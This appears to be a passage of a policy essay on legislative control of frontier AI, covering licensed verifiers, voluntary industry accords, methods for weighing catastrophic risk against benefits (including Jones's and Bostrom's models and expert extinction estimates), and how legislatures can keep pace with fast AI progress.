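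The bill has some protections that the rating system lacked. The government gets the verifier's report as soon as the client does, the Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the findings, and a verifier that misses a danger can lose its licence. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to report too many problems rather than too few. However, it only works if somebody discovers the mistake, and since catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could stay in business for years.

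*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in India that suggests a better way to pay auditors. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements as a check. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

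Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of a frontier model, so repeat checks would be less reliable for AI. But Congress could easily copy the fund and the assignment of auditors by having the Under Secretary charge the largest developers a levy and assign each one a verifier. Developers could no longer choose their verifiers, and verifiers would compete less because they would not have to win clients. With so few clients, independence seems more important than competition.

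### Bodies and promises without a statute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in February 2025. Doing so without passing a law let ministers create it quickly and hire specialists from the industry, and some developers may share more with a partner than with a regulator. But Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release. Access later improved but still depends on the companies, and a minister could close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

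The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name and priorities in June 2025 without needing approval from Congress, which had never authorised it. FedScoop reports that the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have authorised the centre, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. The draft would have made the centre harder to abolish, but the centre's guidelines would have remained voluntary. Congress would also still have had to provide the money in its annual spending bills, because an authorisation only permits spending.

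Companies' promises are even easier to arrange. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. American consumer law against deception might apply if a company publicly claimed to be keeping a promise it was breaking, but a regulator would have to choose to bring the case.

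In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI to President Biden, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 52%, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible, but neither Congress nor the public could tell which ones.

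### How legislatures keep control

Legislators have five main ways to control a body after they have given it power: they can require reports, veto its rules, set its budget, approve its leaders and put an end date on its powers.

| | Reports to the legislature | Veto over rules | Budget | Appointments | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | On the AI Act as a whole | None over the code | Parliament and Council set the EU budget | Parliament approves the Commission, not the code's chairs | None |
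| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yearly, on incidents and on the market for verifiers | Only the general power to repeal agency rules | Congress, but the bill provides no sum | Commerce Secretary names the Under Secretary without a Senate vote | None |
| California SB 813 | Yearly from each verifier; the agency also reports on its working groups | None | State legislature | State Senate confirms the agency's head | None |
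| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory duty | It makes no binding rules | Parliament, through the department's budget | Government appoints | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No duty in a statute of its own | It makes no binding rules | Congress, yearly | Executive appoints | None |
| White House Accord | None | None | None | None | None |

EU legislators kept more control over another part of the AI Act, the computing threshold for riskier models. If the Commission changes the threshold, the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make such changes renews automatically every five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal prevents the power from lapsing by accident, but it also makes it easy for legislators never to reconsider it.

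Legislatures' power to veto rules made by the executive is weak in practice. The House of Commons can annul many kinds of ministerial rule but last did so in 1979. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto the attempt. Congress can now repeal an agency's rule with simple majorities in both chambers, but presidents seldom approve the repeal of their own administration's rules, so the procedure mostly works just after the presidency changes parties.

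Budgets and appointments work better because the executive depends on the legislature for them. An under secretary in an American department normally needs the Senate's approval, and senators can use the hearing to get promises about how the person will enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act would drop this requirement for the official who licenses every verifier. The bill would partly make up for this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report each year on the verification market, including threats to verifiers' independence.

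These controls do little about an executive that fails to act. A court can order an American agency to issue overdue regulations, but the FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for issuing any licence. The AI Act dealt with a similar problem by allowing the Commission to impose common rules itself if the code was not ready by August 2025. Congress could likewise require developers to submit to direct government testing if no licensed verifier existed by a set date. Trahan is still rewriting the bill, so there is time to add such a clause.

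## How to weigh a risk of catastrophe against large benefits, and who should decide

Since the FRONTIER Act leaves open how to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, legislators could choose the method themselves. The main candidates are:

- Expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.
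- Precaution: refuse anything that might cause irreversible harm until its promoters show that it is safe.
- A fixed ceiling: decide in advance the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, and refuse anything above it whatever the benefits.

### One licence, three methods

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, parliament must vote on whether to license a new AI model. The model would save 200,000 lives over ten years by improving diagnosis and speeding up the search for medicines. Government scientists also estimate a 1% chance that it would help someone start a pandemic that kills 5 million people.

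Parliament should approve the licence if it goes by expected value, because a 1% risk of losing 5 million lives is an expected loss of 50,000, and the licence saves 200,000. The expected loss would equal the lives saved at a risk of 4%. A legislator who follows the precautionary rule votes no, because nobody has shown that the model is safe. If parliament has set a risk ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the licence fails because the risk is ten times too high.

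| What parliament believes | Expected value | Precaution | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, 200,000 lives saved | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% risk, 200,000 lives saved | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.05% risk that tests cannot rule out, 200,000 lives saved | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.05% risk that tests cannot rule out, 1,000 lives saved | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

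Only an expected-value calculation gives full weight to the patients who would die without the model. Its weakness is that it requires a probability of catastrophe. If half the scientists believe the risk is 0.1% and half believe it is 10%, the average is 5.05%. None of them believes that figure, but it is enough to reverse the vote.

Precaution avoids this problem but is hard to apply strictly. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed almost no risk. In 1996 Congress replaced the ban for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution ignores the risks of refusing a technology. His objection is weaker when the risk is extinction, because extinction is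 permanent, while a country can recover from a delay in getting a new medicine.

Governments already set fixed limits on some other risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable if it is above 1 in 10,000 a year. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch law sets a stricter limit for floods, capping anyone's risk of drowning behind the main dykes at 1 in 100,000 a year.

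As the last row of the table shows, a ceiling can allow a risk that brings almost no benefit. British regulators deal with this by requiring companies whose risk is already below the ceiling to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. AI has a more basic problem. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model.

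### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones applied expected value to AI as a whole. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to use it. Jones assumes g = 10%, about five times normal American growth, and first tries δ = 1%. The calculation goes as follows:

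1. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.
2. One more year of AI costs each person δ × v. At the start this is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption.
3. The same year of AI raises consumption by 10%. The gain is larger than the cost, so society should continue. (Both apply to every future year, so the length of the future cancels out.)
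4. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should stop when δ × v equals g, which means when v reaches g/δ. Here that is 10.

The answer depends on how quickly v rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises only with the natural logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1, v reaches 10 when 6 + ln(c) = 10, so the stopping point is c = e^4, or about 55. Growing 55-fold at 10% a year takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

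Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how fast extra money loses its value. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a fixed limit, and v = 7c − 1. The stopping point is then where 7c − 1 = 10, so c = 1.57. Consumption reaches that level after 4.5 years, and the total risk over that time is about 4%.

Jones gives results for yearly risks of 1% and 2%. The other rows below put different values into his equations.

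| Yearly risk of extinction | Logarithmic utility: years of use, total risk | Risk aversion of 2: years of use, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1% |
| 2% | None | None |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all, because the loss from the risk equals 12% of consumption from the first year and the gain is only 10%. Using it becomes worthwhile once the yearly risk falls below about 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, a lower yearly risk can lead to a higher total risk, because it makes using AI worthwhile for much longer.

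Nobody knows whether the real figure is 1% or 2%, and Jones calls his two values "completely made up". The model also assumes that the danger ends when society stops using AI, while the extra wealth lasts forever. It assumes no growth without AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds growth that happens without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people would get richer anyway. Houlden later found an error in his calculations of how long to pause AI. With the corrected code, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

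Richer people should also accept less risk from AI. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average has a v of 13 and should refuse any yearly risk above 0.8%. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should accept up to 4%, provided that AI raises their income. Most members of Congress are richer than their voters, so their instincts may be too cautious for the people they represent.

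### If AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. The risk comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. He adds up everyone's future well-being and discounts later years at 1% a year (after allowing for births) plus the yearly death rate, which is also 1%. With a risk aversion of 2, the totals are:

- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325;
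- with AI and the same death rate: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342;
- with AI and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

The first term is the well-being of people with unlimited wealth, and the second is the well-being they lose by having less. Society should adopt AI if the total with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, is above 325, the total without AI. If AI brings only growth, the total is 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total is 458 and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

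Growth can at most remove the second term, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%. Longer life increases the much larger first term. If AI cut the death rate by just a tenth, the same formula would give a limit of nearly 10%, about twice the limit with growth alone.

Some of this comes from counting extra people, because a lower death rate with the same birth rate produces a larger population. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He points out that many people disagree, and their view would lower the limits. Legislators should also ask whether safer, specialised medical systems could provide much of the same benefit, because then only the difference counts as a benefit of the general system.

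### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer life further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He considers only people who are alive now, nearly all of whom will die within a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

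Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would raise this to 400 if it went well. Launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 90%.

Waiting might be better still. As an invented example, if a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and 1% of people die each year, then a year's delay means that 1% of people lose an 80% chance of a long life. That loss is about as bad as 0.8 percentage points of extra risk, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces the risk by more than that. Bostrom's reasoning is similar. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to move quickly towards a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

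In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he thinks Bostrom's paper mostly favours rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more careful than the surgery comparison suggests. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the interests of future people and other factors that a final judgement would need. A reader pointed out in the discussion of the paper that many living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Counting only those people's own years of life leaves out most of that.

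The surgery comparison also fails because a patient can weigh the odds and refuse, whereas a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk whether or not they consent.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, considers a more practical question for a legislature that approves budgets. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In the March 2025 draft, Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

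The 5% figure depends on how much risk the spending removes. If it removed only a fifth, the same reasoning would justify spending about 1% of GDP. In Jones's full model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, or 3,000 times the $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised for the federal testing centre.

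Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. According to DT Next, an Indian news site, he had first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". His estimate depends partly on other people's guesses about the chance of extinction. Few researchers work on AI safety, so Congress could not spend $300 billion well next year. But current budgets are so far below that figure that the testing centre would still look badly underfunded even if Jones's estimate were too high by a factor of 100.

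### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The mean was about 14% because a minority gave very high figures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years.

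These estimates cover different periods, so the last column below spreads each one evenly over its period.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
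| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1% |

The highest yearly figure is about 200 times the lowest. The real danger would not be spread evenly over the years, but the averages allow a rough comparison with the methods above. Only the superforecasters' figure is below the British limit of 0.01% (1 in 10,000) a year, but nearly all of the estimates are below the 1.7% at which Jones's first model rejects AI. Hubinger's estimate has no upper limit. Two legislators who accept the same estimate could therefore vote in opposite ways if one uses a ceiling and the other uses expected value.

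There is some reason to distrust the lowest estimate. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. However, people who underestimate how fast AI will progress are not necessarily wrong about its danger.

More discussion may not lead the experts to agree. In a later project, the same institute ran a weeks-long debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they divided broadly into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that may escape control. The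 least worried knew least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it.

### What legislators can use

Models that depend so heavily on guesses can't settle whether a legislator should accept the risk, but some of their conclusions hold even when the numbers change a lot. If people value extra money much less as they get richer, economic growth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. The strongest argument for taking the risk is that AI could help people live longer and healthier lives. Developers who make that argument should have to provide evidence of how many lives their systems would save and when.

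Legislators can also ask for the break-even point instead of the probability of catastrophe. In the imagined vote, it was 4%. A minister who supports the licence would have to explain why the risk is below 4%, which is easier to debate than whether it is exactly 1%. Congress could require verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to publish the level of risk at which they would have rejected a model.

Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until research has made it safer. Treating the decision as a choice between approving a model and rejecting it permanently exaggerates both the benefits lost by refusing and the need to decide now. Refusing a model for six months, with a list of tests it must pass, gives up much less of the benefit than refusing it permanently.

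### The argument for elected representatives

Even with perfect estimates, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The IPU's 2026 issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, is about the role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks. IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page describes it as a set of practical steps that lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety. The democratic argument behind that role can be put in five steps:

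1. How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a value judgement, because it depends on how people value wealth, longer life and survival.
2. The decision binds everyone, including people who would refuse the risk.
3. The people bound by such a decision should be able to remove whoever makes it.
4. Voters can remove legislators, but not company boards, scientists or private verifiers.
5. Elected representatives should therefore fix the acceptable level of risk.

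Jones's results support the first premise. At a yearly risk of 1%, his answer for how long to run AI rises from 4.5 years to 40 when he changes only the value he assigns to extra money. No laboratory test can settle that value. Chungong calls the trade-off between innovation and safety "inherently political" and wants it debated openly. But the size of the risk is a factual question, and a parliament cannot reduce the risk by voting that a model is safe.

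Central banks and courts are a problem for the third premise, because democracies let officials whom voters cannot remove make decisions that bind everyone. But legislators have usually set the goals or written the laws that these officials apply, so the comparison supports letting experts decide on individual models, but not letting them decide how much risk to accept. WFD similarly warns that a democracy that lets industry define the safety measures risks giving up part of its sovereignty.

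Nobody can vote a government out after human extinction, so accountability has to work in advance. Voters need to know what level of risk their representatives have accepted and what warning signs have appeared. If that level is secret, or hidden in a verifier's method, the third premise is of little use to them.

The fourth premise applies to presidents as well as legislatures, since voters can remove both. But a president can accept a risk without public debate, while a statute normally requires a debate that includes the opposition. A statute also binds the next president until the legislature changes it.

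The British Parliament held a vote of this kind in 2010, when both Houses approved regulations declaring that the benefits of two nuclear reactor designs outweighed any harm they might do to health. Specialist regulators still had to decide whether each design was safe enough to build.

### People without a vote

Future generations cannot vote, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, conclude that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reply that one prominent version of this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. For example, counting only people alive today, cutting the chance of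 extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each.

It is also unclear what a representative of future people should vote for. When Jones gives more weight to the future in his scenario of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen life. But if AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Some parliaments have set up committees for the future, but their members would still have to decide which of these cases to assume.

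The objection about foreigners is stronger. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, yet Congress could accept a risk that falls on everyone. Supporters of the democratic argument can reply that a company in San Francisco represents foreigners even less, and that concern for Americans alone justifies considerable caution. This is a fair reason to prefer Congress to the company, but it does not give Congress the consent of the other 96%. By Jones's reasoning, people in poor countries might accept more risk than Americans if they could rely on a share of the benefits. Congress could give foreign lives full weight when it decides how much risk to accept, and it could support an agreement that gives other countries a say.

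### Short terms and rare events

Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years. If an AI system carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, a member who votes for it has a 98% chance of reaching the next election without one, and can meanwhile take credit for the economic growth it brings. This gives members a strong incentive to accept too much risk.

Legislators sometimes bind themselves for decades. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target for 2050, and only a handful of members of the House of Commons voted against it. A ceiling on AI risk could work the same way, because a government that wanted to exceed it would first have to repeal it in public. Company executives are not obviously better at making long-term commitments, since they report to shareholders every three months.

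Voters may also judge rare dangers badly. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not on preparation for them. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. People can also overreact to rare dangers. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they drove instead of flying.

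Experts can also be wrong about rare events, as the 200-fold spread in their estimates suggests. Still, the evidence on voters is a good reason to leave the estimates to scientists. Legislators should set the ceiling before any licence comes up for a vote, when no company is waiting for an answer and no recent disaster is frightening the public. Since nobody can yet measure a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a frontier model, the statute would also need a rule for uncertain cases, such as refusing a licence if credible estimates fall on both sides of the ceiling.

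## Whether legislatures can know enough and act in time

A limit on risk does little good if legislators set it after the dangerous model exists, or without understanding what they are limiting. There are two well-known arguments for expecting them to do one or the other.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that this leaves some activities under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight.

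Collingridge's dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980, is that society can easily change a technology while it is young but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow", a line that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then companies, workers and customers depend on the technology as it is.

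If the only problem is that legislatures move too slowly, they should hurry, but if Collingridge is right, hurrying may lead them to regulate the wrong thing.

### Thirty-nine months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The member governments did not agree on a position until December 2022. The Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Negotiators reached a deal six months later, and the final votes and legal checks took nearly eight more months. Developers of general-purpose models had no obligations under the Act until August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

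METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it grew about 48-fold in the 39 months the EU took to make its AI law. In 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both reported a doubling time of roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also found faster growth in recent years.

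| Doubling time | Source | Doublings in 39 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019–2025 | 5.6 | 48 times |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 9.1 | 530 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, 2026 | 9.8 | 860 times |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 13.3 | 10,000 times |

The last row covers a short period and few models, so projecting it over three years would be rash. METR measured GPT-4, from March 2023, at three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or about 73-fold if METR's later correction of up to 20% applies in full to Opus.

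These figures are less exact than they look. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. The tasks mostly involve software and research, and a program can usually score them. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole.

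Some laws apply just as well after a 48-fold increase in task length. The EU's ban on scoring citizens by their behaviour covers a model that can work for three days as fully as one that can work for three minutes. Laws go out of date fastest when they depend on a list of techniques, a fixed number or an assumption about how people use the technology. For example, a rule that a person must approve each step is easy to follow when a task has four steps but close to useless when it has 4,000.

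### What the delay allowed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member governments adopted their position on the AI Act. Their text had only a placeholder for general-purpose systems. The Parliament's text added duties for the models those systems are built on, and the final deal created the stricter tier for systemic risk. If the EU had passed the Act within a year of its proposal, the law would have had no chapter on frontier models. The EU was partly lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the text could still be changed.

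Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that legal definitions based on lists of techniques become outdated. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI by a list in an annex that the Commission could update, and the list did not mention generative AI. The Parliament rejected this approach, and the final Act defines AI by what a system does. He is right about lists, but generative AI is a weak example. The annex included deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, so the original definition would have covered it. The proposal lacked duties suited to a model with no particular purpose, which a better definition would not have supplied.

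The EU can move much faster when it has a deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and gave final approval on 29 June, and the law took effect eight months after the proposal. Postponing duties is easier than designing them, but the law also added the ban on sexual images.

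Legislatures can pass laws within days in an emergency. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons took every stage of it on 23 March, without a recorded vote, and it became law on 25 March. Few members can have read its more than 300 pages closely. Prosecutors later reviewed the first 44 charges police brought under the Act and found that all of them were wrong, because the power covered potentially infectious people and the police had no evidence that the accused were infectious. In 2014 Parliament took four days to pass a law on keeping communications data, and courts later found that it conflicted with EU law.

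Britain acted so fast in 2020 partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Legislators could likewise draft a bill for an AI emergency now, hold hearings while there is time for objections, and keep it ready. Such a bill would help more after an incident than during one. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the Coronavirus Act took about twice that long to pass.

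Legislators disagree about how fast to regulate AI. At a forum recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called the democratic legislator "too slow for the technology developments" and wanted solutions within three months. Rodrigo Goni Romero of Uruguay preferred to go slowly and observe Europe, the United States and Brazil. His parliament has passed a general framework with the support of all parties, and he worries that detailed rules would deter investors.

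Each position suits its country fairly well. Uruguay has no frontier developer, so it can wait and learn from other countries' mistakes, but some country has to legislate first. Three months is very short for passing a permanent law, because small companies and civil society groups would barely have time to read a draft before the vote. Three months is a more reasonable target for amending an existing law.

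### Laws that change after they pass

Legislators cannot pass a new AI Act every year, so drafters try to write laws that can adapt, usually by delegating the details to an agency.

A review clause requires somebody to re-examine the law by a set date. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Legislators give up almost no power by including such a clause, but it achieves little unless somebody acts on the review. Four years is also a long interval, enough for 12 doublings at the four-month rate.

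A review that ends in a vote is stronger but can still be weak in practice. The Coronavirus Act let the Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In September 2020 members had 90 minutes to debate the powers and could only accept or reject them as a block. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them.

Laws with adjustable thresholds usually let an official make the adjustments. Congress could instead write a formula into the statute, such as a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and halves every eight months, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates training methods improve. Legislators would keep control but would be relying on a forecast. After four years the threshold would have halved six times, to about 1.6 × 10^24. If training methods had stopped improving after the first year, the law would then cover many models no more dangerous than the ones it had exempted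 at the start.

Event-triggered powers can be used only after a particular kind of event occurs. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations without a bill, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act works on the same principle but does not require a legislative vote. In granting such powers, legislators let whoever declares the emergency decide when to act.

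A measurable trigger would leave less to the official's discretion. A statute could, for example, require government testing of any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. But METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could yet reliably tell when a model had passed 100. A trigger needs a test that is reliable at its threshold, and legislators would have to pay for one.

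For frontier AI, the British combination looks best. An official can act as soon as a defined event occurs, and the power expires quickly unless the legislature votes to keep it. Congress could add such a vote to the FRONTIER Act in a few lines.

### Is late control always too late?

The harsh version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late, is false. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson reviews four decades of environmental and safety rules and finds that regulation often starts late but catches up. Countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. They could do so because chemists already understood exhaust fumes, even when the engines were new.

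Engineers knew much less about what could go wrong with nuclear power and aviation. Regulators succeeded anyway because the risks came from a limited number of facilities under competent operators, who could build in several layers of protection. Parson finds that the hard cases include broad, loosely defined capabilities that spread widely. AI as a whole is one, but developers train frontier models in a few very large data centres, which makes training more like nuclear power. Legislators therefore have their best chance of control before a developer releases a model.

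Catching up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, as Parson himself warns. Many extreme risks fail that test.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma made control hopeless. Genus and Stirling describe his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing decisions that people can correct later. A legislature could apply this to public contracts by requiring that a hospital or tax office be able to switch from one company's model to another's. His advice also suggests taking the most care over decisions that are hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, so publication of the most capable models deserves scrutiny beforehand, even from legislators who would leave most other releases alone.

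### Expert advice: OTA and its successors

To act early, legislators need to understand a technology's effects early. One source of that understanding is technology assessment, which is expert analysis of those effects prepared for legislators by a body independent of the executive and industry. The best-known such body was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

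A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which studies OTA would do, usually at a committee's request. The staff, about 140 permanent employees in OTA's last years, brought together a panel of outside experts and interested groups for each study and sent drafts to reviewers. The report set out several policy options without recommending one. This made it harder for either party to dismiss the work, though it frustrated members who wanted an answer.

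Congress sometimes used the reports. In 1983 OTA found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. In 1984 a paper for OTA concluded that a perfect missile defence in space was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, and OTA refused after outside reviewers supported it. The refusal is good evidence of OTA's independence, but Congress went on funding the missile defence programme for years.

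After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they looked for savings in Congress's own budget and ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which was about $22 million a year. Critics said the office's reports duplicated other work and often arrived too late. A large study took 18 months to two years, which was slow in 1990 and would be a bigger problem for AI. If the length of task a model could handle doubled every four months, it would grow between 23-fold and 64-fold before the study was published.

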